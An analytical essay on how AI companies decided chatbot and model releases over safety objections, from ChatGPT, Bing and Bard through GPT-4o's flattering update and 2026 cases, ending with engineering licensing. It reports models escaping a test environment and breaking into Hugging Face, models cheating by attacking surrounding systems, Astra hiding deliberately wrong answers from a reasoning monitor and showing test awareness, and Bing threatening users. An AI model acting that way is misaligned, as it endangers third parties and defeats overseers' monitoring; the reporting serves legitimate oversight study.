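OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Former director Helen Toner said on a podcast in May 2024 that the board had received no warning and "learned about ChatGPT on Twitter" (BNN Bloomberg, 2024). She repeated the claim under oath in 2026 and said she was used to the board not being informed, according to the Daily Journal. Shivon Zilis's testimony at the same trial supports her account.

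OpenAI's chair, Bret Taylor, replied in 2024 that the company was disappointed that Toner kept returning to these issues. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI also cited the WilmerHale review of Altman's dismissal. The review's findings about why the board dismissed Altman, a year after ChatGPT's launch, do not contradict Toner's account of how the directors heard about ChatGPT.

Toner objected to the board's exclusion, not to a particular flaw in the model, and no safety reviewer is publicly known to have recommended against the launch. OpenAI's staff seem to have considered ChatGPT a small demonstration. Karen Hao and Charlie Warzel reported in The Atlantic in 2023 that some employees bet on how many people would use it in its first week. The highest guess was 100,000, and ChatGPT passed a million users in five days. Its model was also closely related to ones OpenAI already sold to software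 developers. This makes the failure to tell the board easier to understand. But if directors hear only about launches that executives consider important, they cannot correct an executive who wrongly considers a launch unimportant.

### The test in India

Microsoft, which had invested in OpenAI and used its models, had a more formal arrangement with the company. In 2021 the two companies set up the process for a joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft said in a 2023 document for the British government that they had defined capability thresholds, and that a model reaching one would trigger a review before its first release or its use in another product. The board had reviewed several models this way, including GPT-4.

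Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher at OpenAI, told Roose (2024) that in 2022 Microsoft quietly tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India, using an early version of GPT-4, without the deployment safety board's approval. He had heard that the board learned of the test from reports of Bing behaving strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider rollout.

Microsoft's account changed several times. When journalists asked in February 2023 about earlier tests of the chatbot, code-named Sydney, a spokesperson said they took place "more than a year ago", according to Futurism's *Beta Busted*. Microsoft then said that it had begun testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India in late 2020, according to Fortune (2023). The company did not mention GPT-4 either time. In June 2024 another spokesperson, Frank Shaw, told Roose that the Indian tests had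 not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Shaw said that Microsoft had found, after more research, that Bing had run a small test mixing in results from an early version of GPT-4. He added that the safety board had not reviewed the test beforehand but had approved it later.

Microsoft's denial affected how people judged Kokotajlo before the company withdrew it. Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* described the Indian test as his only specific complaint and noted that Microsoft denied it. Shaw may have made an honest mistake, since a large company can lose track of a small test. If so, Microsoft's records were so poor that, 18 months later, its spokesperson did not know which model had been answering its users.

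The board's later approval may mean that it would have allowed the test anyway. Kokotajlo said that the companies' safety procedures rarely seemed to slow anything down. But reviewers who see a test only after it has started are under pressure to approve it, because a refusal would expose a breach of the rules. According to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman had not told OpenAI's directors that Microsoft ran the test without approval, so they could not object. OpenAI later said it had spent six months making GPT-4 safer before releasing it in March 2023, but for part of that time an early version was already answering people in India.

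### Bing chat

Microsoft launched its new Bing on 7 February 2023. In April, Nico Grant and Karen Weise reported in The New York Times that ethicists and other employees had written several documents about the planned chatbot in 2022. The employees warned that the technology could flood Facebook groups with disinformation, weaken critical thinking and erode the factual foundation of modern society.

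Warren's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about Bing’s bizarre AI responses* summarises a Wall Street Journal report, based on unnamed sources, that OpenAI had urged Microsoft to move slowly in adding GPT-4 to Bing because the chatbot might give inaccurate and unpredictable answers. OpenAI's prediction was accurate, though it also had a commercial reason to want a slower launch, since Bing would compete with ChatGPT.

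Within days of the launch, the chatbot was threatening users and telling them about its consciousness (The Decoder's *Microsoft knew the Bing bot was a little weird*). In a long conversation with Roose, it said it loved him and urged him to leave his wife. Microsoft found that these problems tended to occur in long chats, and ten days after the launch it limited users to five inputs per chat and 50 messages a day (IBTimes UK's *Microsoft ignored OpenAI's warning about launching unfinished Bing Chat service*). It began to relax the limits within a week.

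One of Microsoft's safeguards helps explain why long chats were difficult. The company tried to keep the chatbot's answers "grounded", meaning supported by information given to the model. Microsoft (2023) counted recent conversation as such information, along with web search results, so a user's earlier claim could help support the chatbot's next answer. Grounding also does little to prevent threats, because most threats are not factual claims.

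### Google's Bard

Google had been more cautious than its rivals until ChatGPT's success. In December 2022 its leaders declared a "code red" and accepted more risk, according to *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg investigation republished by Insurance Journal and based on internal documents and accounts from 18 current and former workers. That month Jen Gennai, who led the group responsible for upholding Google's AI principles, told the group it might have to compromise. Google scored products on their readiness for release. Child safety would still need 100 per cent, but 80 or 85 per cent might be enough for fairness, Google's term for reducing bias.

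Google then asked employees to try its chatbot, Bard. One called it "a pathological liar". Another found that when asked how to land a plane, Bard regularly gave advice that would have led to a crash, and a third said its answers about scuba diving would probably cause serious injury or death. In February 2023 an employee posted a message that began "Bard is worse than useless" and asked the company not to launch it. Nearly 7,000 people viewed the message, and many agreed that Bard contradicted itself or got simple facts badly wrong.

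Two of Gennai's reviewers formally recommended against launching Bard in March. Grant and Weise reported that Gennai changed their risk evaluation, removing the recommendation and playing down the severity of the risks. Gennai told the reporters that reviewers were not supposed to say whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment. She said she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions" and added more risks and harms to the evaluation.

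Gennai also told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She had sent the expanded analysis to a group of senior leaders from product, research and business, who approved a limited experimental launch with stronger safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to the public later that month.

These accounts are partly compatible, since Gennai could have added risks and also removed the recommendation. They conflict over whether she made the remaining risks look smaller. If she did, the senior leaders decided without knowing how worried the reviewers were. Even if she made the analysis more accurate, the leaders would have learned more from reading the reviewers' original recommendation alongside her corrections. The reviewers had no veto, and Bloomberg's sources said most ethics reviews of Google's products were voluntary.

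### Which objections were borne out

| Launch | Objection or warning | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | Nobody told the board in advance | Borne out by sworn testimony |
| India test | The safety board had not approved it | Borne out, as Microsoft confirmed |
| Bing | It would give inaccurate and unpredictable answers | Borne out within days |
| Bing | It could flood Facebook groups with disinformation | Not borne out for Bing |
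| Bing | It could weaken critical thinking and erode shared facts | Cannot be judged |
| Bard | It got simple facts wrong | Borne out |
| Bard | It was worse than useless | Probably not borne out |
| Bard | Its advice could kill someone | Cannot be judged |

The complaints about ChatGPT's launch and the test in India concern procedure, so a good outcome would not resolve them. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, made this point in testimony about a disputed safety review of a later OpenAI model. According to the Piedmont Exedra, he said a board could not accept a chief executive skipping a review and misleading colleagues about it, even if the model turned out to be safe. Elon Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer, and he was assuming that the allegations were true, but the principle does not depend on either fact.

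In February 2023, before Bard's release, a Google advertisement showed the chatbot wrongly crediting the James Webb Space Telescope with the first picture of a planet outside the solar system. Soon after the launch, the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, prompted Bard with 100 false narratives. Bard went along with 96 of them, and it indicated that the claim was disputed or wrong in only 18 of those cases, according to Fortune (2023). It repeated a conspiracy theory about Covid-19 when the testers spelled the name "C0v1d". The testers were trying to make Bard fail, so these figures do not show how often it misled ordinary users.

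Google later improved Bard and turned it into Gemini, which many people use. That makes "worse than useless" look like an exaggeration, but it is weak evidence about the first version. After the Facebook warning, AI-generated spam did spread on the site, but nobody has traced a flood of it to Bing. Researchers would also struggle to separate Bing's effect on critical thinking from the effects of other chatbots, social media and schools.

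It is hard to establish whether Bard's advice hurt anyone. Investigators examine plane crashes closely, and none is known to have blamed Bard. After a diving accident, probably no one would search the diver's chat history. Lawsuits against OpenAI may eventually show how courts trace this kind of harm. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* (2026) reports that the parents of a woman who died allege that ChatGPT drew up a 25-day plan for her to stop taking her seizure drug and told her to hide it from her doctors. Law360's *Calif. Man Says ChatGPT Fueled Bipolar Delusion, Self-Harm* covers a claim that the chatbot deepened a user's delusions and encouraged him to attempt suicide. These allegations are unproven, and the first concerns GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, so even a verdict for the parents would not show that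 the reviewers were right about Bard.

Reviewers did best when they described how a chatbot behaved, which they could observe directly. Their record on predicting what it would do to society is much less clear, as one would expect from Kahneman and Klein's work on expertise. Being right about a flaw also does not settle whether to launch, because a reviewer could have been right that Bard made dangerous mistakes but wrong that the public would be better off if Google waited. Some Google employees thought the company had done enough safety checks and that Bard was safer than its competitors.

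### Whether release taught more than review would have

Executives defended these launches partly by arguing that companies learn things from users that they cannot learn from testers. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, told Roose in February 2023 that Bing's strange behaviour would have been "impossible to discover in the lab". Altman made a broader argument in the magazine profile *Does Sam Altman Know What He’s Creating?* He said he had "zero regrets" about releasing ChatGPT and considered it a great public service, because OpenAI could otherwise have kept building in private and surprised the world with something much more powerful.

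Scott's argument is strong for rare faults. Suppose a chatbot does something alarming in one conversation out of 5,000. If 40 testers each hold 50 conversations, there is a 67 per cent chance that none of them will see it. In a limited release that produces 100,000 conversations, it should appear about 20 times. Users also try things that testers would not think of.

The argument is weaker for common faults. If one long Bing chat in 50 turned hostile, 200 long test chats would have had a 98 per cent chance of revealing the problem. Testers could have found it without a public launch, provided they thought to hold long chats.

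Microsoft had already run a limited release. On 23 November 2022, eleven weeks before the launch, a user in India complained on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had called him "irrelevant and doomed". Fortune could not authenticate the exchange, but the replies resembled those other users received in February. Microsoft told Semafor that its tests in India had helped inform its work on the new Bing. If so, the company either missed the complaints or launched without fixing the problem. A staged release is useful only if someone reads the results of one stage before approving the next. Microsoft could also have launched with the limit of five inputs per chat, which was simple enough to introduce within ten days of the launch.

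Altman's argument also leaves out the effect on competitors. ChatGPT's release probably pushed other companies to deploy their own chatbots, according to an article republished by the AI Now Institute, and Bloomberg's account of Google's code red supports this. Sarah Myers West, the institute's managing director, called the competition "a race to the bottom". The release did give the public time to get used to chatbots, but it also cut into the time Google's reviewers had to examine one.

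Users bear some of the harm from this kind of learning, often without knowing that they are part of a test. William Saunders, a former OpenAI research engineer, told Roose that he had not signed up to put things into the world and fix them afterwards. A small release with clear warnings was still a reasonable way to learn about a chatbot whose failures were mostly wrong or unpleasant answers. It would be a poor way to find out whether a model can help someone make a biological weapon, because the first clear evidence could be an attack.

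### What the leaked cases leave out

Journalists are much more likely to hear about a launch that went ahead over objections than about one that executives stopped. Suppose reviewers object to 1,000 launches, and executives stop 600 and approve 400. If journalists learn of 1 per cent of the stopped launches and 10 per cent of the approved ones, they will know of 6 stopped launches and 40 approved ones. From those 46 cases, executives would seem to overrule reviewers 87 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 40 per cent.

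Leaks can also make reviewers look more accurate than they are. Suppose 400 launches went ahead over reviewers' objections, and half of them caused trouble. If journalists learn of 15 per cent of the launches that caused trouble and 5 per cent of the rest, they will report 30 objections that proved correct and 10 that did not. The reviewers would seem to be right 75 per cent of the time.

A few of the stopped launches are known. The Wall Street Journal reported in March 2023 that Google had repeatedly refused to release a chatbot built by two of its researchers, at least once because it did not meet the company's standards for safety and fairness. The researchers left and founded Character.AI. Anthropic also had a chatbot in 2022 but held it back until March 2023. In a paper published that year, Toner and her co-authors contrasted this decision with ChatGPT's launch. Nobody can say whether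 releasing either chatbot earlier would have done harm, so these decisions are even harder to judge than the launches.

Many overruled objections must also have stayed secret. OpenAI used to ask departing employees to promise not to criticise the company, or risk losing shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused to sign, putting about $1.7 million, most of his wealth, at risk. OpenAI later said it had never taken back anyone's shares and would drop the clause. Ethics staff at Google told Bloomberg that speaking up had become futile, so some reviewers with doubts about a product may never have recorded an objection.

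## Release decisions since 2024 under written safety rules

OpenAI's safety staff had more written rules to cite when the company launched GPT-4o in May 2024 than the Google reviewers who had objected to Bard. The first version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, then five months old, required staff to test new models for severe risks and allowed a release only if the remaining risk was "medium" or lower. Such rules have made it harder for a company to skip a review, but they have had less effect on whose view prevails when the evidence is late, vague or disputed.

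### GPT-4o's compressed tests

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The Washington Post reported in July that members of the safety team had felt pressure to finish the tests by a date OpenAI's leaders had already chosen. The company had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. The Post's sources said the tests took one week. The Wall Street Journal later reported that safety staff had nine days, worked 20-hour days and had no time to double-check their work.

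An OpenAI spokesperson told the Post the company had not cut corners but acknowledged the launch had been stressful for staff. A member of the preparedness team, which ran the tests, called them sufficient but said the company was rethinking how it conducted them.

According to the Journal's sources, a further analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. OpenAI's system card, a public safety report published in August, rated the model's persuasion risk as medium. The framework allowed release at that level, so more time might have let OpenAI fix the problem before the launch without preventing the launch.

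Neither newspaper described executives overruling a recommendation to wait. The executives didn't need to, because they controlled the schedule. A duty to test protects the public much less if the people who want the launch also decide how long the tests can take. Suppose a full set of tests would find a dangerous flaw 90 per cent of the time and a hurried set 60 per cent. The hurried tests would miss the flaw four times as often, but a chief executive who read only the conclusion would see the same clean result whenever either set missed it.

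### The update that flattered users

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, and ChatGPT became so eager to please that it endorsed users' doubts, anger and impulsive plans. In an account published a week later, OpenAI said it had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The results of automated tests and a trial with a small share of users had looked good, but some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI's leaders launched the update anyway, began withdrawing it three days later and called the launch the wrong decision.

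The testers were worried about tone and style but had not identified flattery as the fault, and OpenAI had no test for it. Like the nurses who sensed infections before they could explain how, they gave a correct warning that was hard to act on. The users' ratings were easier to measure, but OpenAI could learn very little about this fault from them, because people who enjoy flattery will rate a flattering model highly.

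A vague warning can still justify a delay. Suppose one update in ten has a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 60 per cent of the faulty updates and 20 per cent of the sound ones. After they express unease, the chance of a fault is

(0.10 × 0.60) / (0.10 × 0.60 + 0.90 × 0.20) = 25 per cent

The update is probably fine, but if a week's delay would cost $5 million and prevent $50 million of harm from a faulty update, waiting is worthwhile when the chance of a fault is above 5/50, or 10 per cent.

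OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It promised to treat problems with a model's behaviour as reasons to block a launch, even when the evidence was a tester's impression and the user data looked good, but it did not give testers a veto. It also planned an extra trial phase for volunteers.

The Preparedness Framework would not have stopped the update, because it deals with severe harm and OpenAI had dropped persuasion from the tracked risks in the version published ten days earlier. OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because the model ran on OpenAI's own computers.

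### Astra from August to September 2026

The next major test of OpenAI's rules followed a research failure that the company disclosed in July 2026. Unreleased models had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Not For Private Gain describes how staff missed chances to stop them. On 27 June OpenAI's responders linked suspicious activity to a hacking evaluation but advised that stopping it "was not required". The models crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI repaired it and resumed hacking evaluations three days later.

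That advice appears to have come from technical staff, and no launch depended on it. Experts who work closely with a system can become used to its strange behaviour, so the case is a reason not to assume they will always choose caution.

Over a few days in early August, test results for a different model, Astra, improved enough that OpenAI's experts could not rule out Critical cyberattack ability. OpenAI reached this conclusion on the night of 6 August and published it the next day. Without waiting for proof of danger, it paused internal work that did not meet stricter security rules and said it would ask government agencies and selected safety organisations to test the model.

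OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) described a wider slowdown. The company had paused reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and error from rewards, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI later said the two-week pause followed the Hugging Face breach, so the Astra finding was not the only cause. The company wrote of "great cost and delays" to its research but gave no figures.

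One new rule at OpenAI lets technical staff stop some work without first persuading an executive. When the company's monitoring system raises an alert of the highest priority, it summons the safety, security and research teams. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, they are supposed to pause the activity. The rule covers training and testing, where a pause may lose a few hours of computing, but not product launches.

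Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported that a significant number of research projects were still on hold in mid-August. OpenAI restarted the large training run on 28 August, after introducing its new security requirements. On 1 September it rated Astra Critical and, in the same announcement, said the safeguards were good enough for release. It launched Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning.

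### The evidence behind the launch

OpenAI planned to give Astra's most advanced hacking abilities first to a small group of testers and then to approved defenders. To limit what everyone else could do, it relied on the model's refusals, filters and a monitor that can halt a task. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of prompts designed to get around its refusal to help with cyberattacks, compared with 59 per cent for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol.

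Refusals alone would not stop a persistent attacker. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, an attacker would have about a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The prompts were deliberately difficult, though, and OpenAI ran this test without the other safeguards. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that four outside firms also attacked the full system and found no method that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious failure.

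OpenAI also tested whether Astra would repeat the Hugging Face breach. It gave models extremely hard hacking tasks and a tempting way to cheat by attacking the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its usual safeguards, tried this in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. Six days after the launch, OpenAI clarified that finding no failures in its alignment tests did not establish that the model would be reliable elsewhere. In a later appendix, Astra's reasoning was reported to show awareness of being in a test in 8.8 per cent of simulated coding tasks, compared with 2.6 per cent for Sol.

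Other results made the evidence harder to trust. Researchers told Astra to answer questions wrongly on purpose and to hide this. A monitor that read only the model's reasoning caught fewer than 11 per cent of these wrong answers, compared with nearly all of Sol's. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably detect such deception if Astra attempted it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledged the problem but stressed that these findings came largely from tests in which researchers had instructed the model to evade monitoring. The UK's AI Security Institute had limited time with Astra and could not finish testing how well people could monitor the model during long tasks.

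Evaluators had also made choices that pushed the ratings towards caution. Astra scored 63 per cent on one biology test, below the warning level of 80, but OpenAI raised the score to 90 by counting refusals as correct answers, because a refusal can hide what a model knows. As a result, Astra passed the warning level on three of the four tests for the High threshold instead of two. In cybersecurity, the outside firm Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target, but OpenAI accepted the more alarming evidence from its own experts, who had watched Astra break into a hardened browser and operating system.

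So the experts' caution seems to have prevailed in the rating. But the decision to launch also required someone to accept the risk that the tests had missed something. There was no written standard for safeguards at the Critical level, so OpenAI's leaders had wide discretion over how much evidence was enough.

### The advisers and the board

The system card reports that a confidential version of the safeguards evidence informed both the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and leadership's finding that the safeguards were sufficient. The group therefore gave advice before the launch, and the wording suggests that it supported the release. OpenAI has not published the recommendation or disclosed whether it had conditions attached or whether any members disagreed.

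The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) had urged OpenAI that July to remove leadership's ability to override the SAG. Nothing in the public record shows that leadership overrode the SAG on Astra. If the two agreed, the launch reveals little about who would have prevailed in a dispute.

Even less is public about the role of the board's Safety and Security Committee. In September 2024 OpenAI announced that the committee and the full board had reviewed the safety assessment of o1, an earlier model. The system card's passage on Astra's approval mentions only the SAG and leadership, and the 1 September announcement does not attribute any of the delays to the committee. The committee may have reviewed Astra in private. The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that the committee belongs to, says the committee's role covers safety practices across the company.

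The best evidence of the committee's influence is the testimony its chair, Zico Kolter, gave in May 2026, before the Astra decision. He said the committee had formally requested two delays, and had often asked for more information before its final review, which also held up models. He reported no pushback. Executives may respect the committee's authority, or the committee may not yet have asked for a delay that they considered very expensive. In an interview in Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's concerns went beyond catastrophe to the full range of safety and security problems in widely used AI, which would include chatbots that harm users' mental health.

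### Two disputes over OpenAI's process

The Financial Times reported in August 2026 that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face breach. The team had assessed catastrophic risks and designed safeguards against them, work that the newspaper said had passed to senior staff in existing teams, with separate people responsible for biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI reportedly described the change as streamlining before a share sale. The company replied that it had not disbanded the team and that research leaders for each area reported to Saachi Jain, its head of safety (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*), but the newspaper did not withdraw its report.

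Both sides agree that different people were responsible for different risks, so the dispute is partly about whether they still formed a team. Dividing the work could assign each risk to someone who knows it well, but it could also make it harder to notice a danger that combines several areas, such as a model that can hack and also conceal its reasoning. The effect depends largely on whether Jain had the time and authority to combine the findings, which OpenAI's reply does not establish. The change came about a week before the company's first warning about Astra, but there is no public evidence that the change affected the assessment.

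The second dispute concerns California's AI safety law, SB 53. The Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, alleges that OpenAI broke the law at least three times in 2026, including with Astra's release. *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI promises in its Frontier Governance Framework to place every new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers: cyberattack, weapons of mass destruction, harmful manipulation and loss of control. OpenAI did not publish these tiers for Astra or for the two GPT-5.6 releases before it.

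OpenAI said it was "confident" that it complied with the law, and pointed to the risk findings in its system cards. It repeated that the Preparedness Framework was the foundation of its approach, and said the newer document explains how its practices meet legal requirements. That answer is weakest on loss of control, which the Preparedness Framework does not rate as a separate danger. Astra's system card discusses unauthorised actions by the model at length but does not give the rating OpenAI promised, so the Midas Project appears to have a reasonable case that the company departed from its own text. Whether this broke the law is still unsettled.

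Publishing only a discussion, without assigning a tier, also gives a company's leaders more freedom to decide what the evidence means. If the framework requires a tier, experts have to commit to a finding that executives and outsiders can compare with the safeguards.

### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos Preview

Anthropic made a more restrictive choice in April 2026, when it announced that it would not make Claude Mythos Preview generally available, mainly because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, it instead gave access to about 50 organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, so that they could fix their software before attackers had similar tools. Anthropic hoped to offer models of this class widely once it had better safeguards.

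Anthropic presented the restriction as the company's decision. Its announcement did not name who made that decision or describe a recommendation from safety staff, the board or the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company said it had discussed the model's abilities with US officials, but did not say they had asked for the restriction. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether Anthropic's experts persuaded reluctant executives or the executives proposed the restriction themselves.

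Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require it to withhold general access either, according to the model's system card. This is a point in favour of executive judgement, since the leaders went further than their rules demanded. But they could also have released the model without breaking the policy, and their successors could choose differently in a similar case.

Anthropic promised the participants up to $100 million in free use of the model and gave $4 million to groups that protect open-source software. The $100 million is the price of the service, so providing it probably cost Anthropic less. Its largest cost may have been lost sales, for which it gave no estimate. Anthropic's annualised revenue had just passed $30 billion. If a general release would have raised that by 5 per cent, the restriction cost about $125 million a month in revenue. The net loss would be smaller, because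 Mythos Preview was expensive to run and Anthropic could use the same computers to serve other customers. The programme also brought the company publicity and closer ties with large customers.

OpenAI later limited Astra's most dangerous abilities and sold the rest, while Anthropic had restricted all of Mythos Preview. By August both companies were releasing some models to selected partners first, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Anthropic maintained that its safeguards prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's. But it had found evidence that its own models had broken into real systems during tests, so its confidence did not clearly justify continuing to train at full speed.

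### Staff doubts about unreleased models

By November 2026, many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed that their companies' most powerful internal models could be released safely, according to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates at the two companies (Mills, 2026, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*). Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted to stop training new models. Researchers and employees with direct knowledge of the risks feared that executives would put profit before safety, and several said that executives had lost touch with how serious the dangers were.

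OpenAI answered that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security. Six days after the article appeared, Dario Amodei announced Anthropic's pause in general releases. The pause fits what the staff wanted, but the timing does not show that their complaints caused it.

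The sources were anonymous, and worried people have more reason to speak to a journalist than contented ones. The article is good evidence that serious disagreement existed, but it cannot show what share of the technical staff held these views. It also reports a fear about future decisions rather than a case of executives overruling a recommendation.

Some employees favoured keeping the strongest models inside the companies. Anthropic's spokesperson objected that "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and the Hugging Face breach supports this, since unreleased models carried it out. An unreleased model may also avoid some of the scrutiny of a launch. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers internal use, but Not For Private Gain notes that the framework OpenAI adopted under California law mostly concerns models available outside the company. If experts could veto only public releases,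 executives could still use a dangerous model for their own research.

### What confidentiality hides

No public evidence shows that OpenAI's leaders launched a model against the SAG's recommendation, or that the SAG stopped a launch they wanted. Experts most clearly lost over the April 2025 update, when testers had only an impression to set against favourable figures. Their evidence most clearly slowed a company down in the case of Astra, but the executives also had other reasons to wait. The Hugging Face breach had embarrassed the company, and another one could have brought lawsuits or government action. The written rules probably strengthened the case for a delay, but nobody outside OpenAI can say how long the delay would have lasted without them.

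When companies keep internal objections secret, outsiders can't tell whether a safety group influences release decisions. In a hypothetical case, two companies have each released 20 models with their safety group's approval. At the first, the group objected to eight of the original plans and approved them only after executives changed them. At the second, the group never objected because its members expected executives to ignore them. Outsiders would see 20 launches and 20 favourable recommendations at both companies.

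Developers have good reasons to keep some evidence private, since a description of how testers defeated a filter could help an attacker. Those reasons do not apply to how the SAG's members voted, which of their conditions leadership rejected, or when the board's committee asked for a delay. If OpenAI published these details about Astra, outsiders could begin to tell whether its experts had influenced the launch or only approved it.

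## Licensed engineers and the duty to put public safety first

OpenAI's executives appoint the members of the Safety Advisory Group that advises them, and can replace those members after a year. An engineer who approves the plans for a bridge is often an employee too, but part of that engineer's authority comes from a licence issued by a state government. An employer can dismiss a licensed engineer but cannot take away the licence, and it cannot lawfully build from certain plans until a licensed engineer has approved them.

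### How a licence works

Wyoming passed the first US engineering licensing law in 1907, and every state had one by 1950, as civil engineer Stuart Walesh explains in *Engineering Licensing-Exemptions Put the Public at Unnecessary Risk* (Machine Design, 2022). To become a professional engineer, a candidate needs an accredited degree and four years of increasingly responsible experience, and must pass two exams. The first covers engineering fundamentals and is usually taken around the end of the degree. The second tests minimum competence in one discipline, such as civil or mechanical engineering.

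A licensed engineer in "responsible charge" of a project directs the work and answers for it, though unlicensed staff may do much of it. The engineer approves the plans by stamping them with a personal seal, and building departments generally refuse permits for major structures if the plans lack one. In Missouri, the seal is the legal equivalent of a signature, according to the state's Court of Appeals in *Duncan v. Missouri Board for Architects, Professional Engineers & Land Surveyors* (1988). It makes the engineer personally responsible for the whole engineering project, unless the engineer disclaims particular documents in writing. The state's board can suspend or revoke a licence for incompetence, misconduct, gross negligence or fraud.

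An engineer can stop a project by withholding a seal, so the burden of persuasion falls on whoever wants to go ahead, not on the engineer. At OpenAI, by contrast, a launch that the chief executive has approved proceeds unless the board or its safety committee steps in.

The employer may still find someone else to seal the plans. Ott Law describes a Missouri case in which an architect refused to seal plans until the developer, Landmark, paid an extra $17,000. Landmark hired an engineer, Bruce Bird, to finish and seal them. That dispute was about money, but a company could respond to a safety objection in the same way. Suppose each licensed engineer has an independent 80 per cent chance of refusing to approve a dangerous design. A company willing to ask five of them has about a 67 per cent chance (1 − 0.8⁵) of getting a seal. A licence therefore protects the public much better if the next engineer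 and the authorities learn of a refusal.

The code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers (NSPE) bars an engineer in private practice from reviewing a colleague's work for the same client without that colleague's knowledge, unless the colleague has left the job. If a client insists on plans that break engineering standards, the code requires the engineer to refuse to seal them, notify the proper authorities and withdraw from the project.

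The code's first rule is that engineers shall "hold paramount the safety, health, and welfare of the public". Engineers must also serve their employers faithfully, but public safety comes first when the two duties conflict. An engineer whose judgement is overruled in a way that endangers life or property must notify the employer or client "and such other authority as may be appropriate". Promises of confidentiality do not remove this duty. According to NSPE, its ethics board found that an engineer acted unethically by keeping quiet about known safety violations because of an agreement with the client.

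NSPE is a private society, so breaking its code is not in itself grounds for losing a licence. But state boards enforce their own rules of conduct, many of which contain similar duties. These duties go further than the AI laws in California and Illinois, which protect safety staff who report a danger but do not require them to report it. A duty to report can also help engineers who are pressured to stay quiet, because they can reply that silence might end their careers.

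### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways in the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, fell into a crowded lobby, killing 114 people and injuring at least 186. The case shows how an engineer's seal assigns responsibility, but also that it may do little to make the engineer careful.

The walkways hung one above the other, at the second and fourth floors. In the original design, six steel rods ran from the roof down through both, and each walkway had its own connections to the rods. The steel fabricator, Havens, found this hard to make and proposed two sets of rods. One set would hang the fourth-floor walkway from the roof, and the other would hang the second-floor walkway from the fourth-floor one, so the fourth-floor connections would carry the weight of both. Together the walkways weighed 142,000 pounds. If they weighed the same, the change raised the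 load on each of the six fourth-floor connections from about 12,000 pounds to about 24,000, not counting people.

Even the connections on the original drawings did not meet the city's building code. Daniel Duncan, the engineer in direct charge of the work, told an architect that the new arrangement was sound without having done the necessary calculations. When a technician asked about the change, Duncan called it "basically the same". Jack Gillum, the president of the engineering firm, had put his seal on the structural drawings without reviewing the crucial one or making sure anyone else had.

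They also missed a later chance to find the fault. Part of the atrium roof collapsed during construction, and the owner paid the firm to check the design of the whole atrium. Gillum promised to personally check every connection in the hotel. The firm checked only the roof steel, then reported that the walkways were satisfactory.

Missouri's licensing board filed a complaint in February 1984. After a 27-day hearing, a state commission found the engineers grossly negligent, and the board revoked both men's licences and the firm's. Duncan and Gillum argued that engineers customarily left such connections to the fabricator. The Missouri Court of Appeals ruled that custom could not override the licensing law, and that an engineer could not delegate responsibility for a project he had sealed. Gillum was therefore responsible for Duncan's failures as well as his own.

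This clearly answers the problem of many hands. The court also held that the board could have disciplined the engineers even if the walkways had never fallen, because they broke their duty when they approved the design. A board can therefore act before a disaster, whereas someone suing for damages usually has to wait for one.

In practice, though, the complaint came two and a half years after the deaths. Gillum, a qualified engineer who headed the firm and was legally responsible for the drawings, sealed one that he had not checked, and no profit-minded managers had overruled the experts.

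### Challenger and the "management hat"

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart shortly after its launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's solid-fuel booster rockets for NASA, had found the danger, explained it and recommended delaying the launch. Rubber seals called O-rings were meant to keep hot gas from escaping through the joints between sections of each booster. The engineers feared that cold would stiffen the rubber and make it slower to seal.

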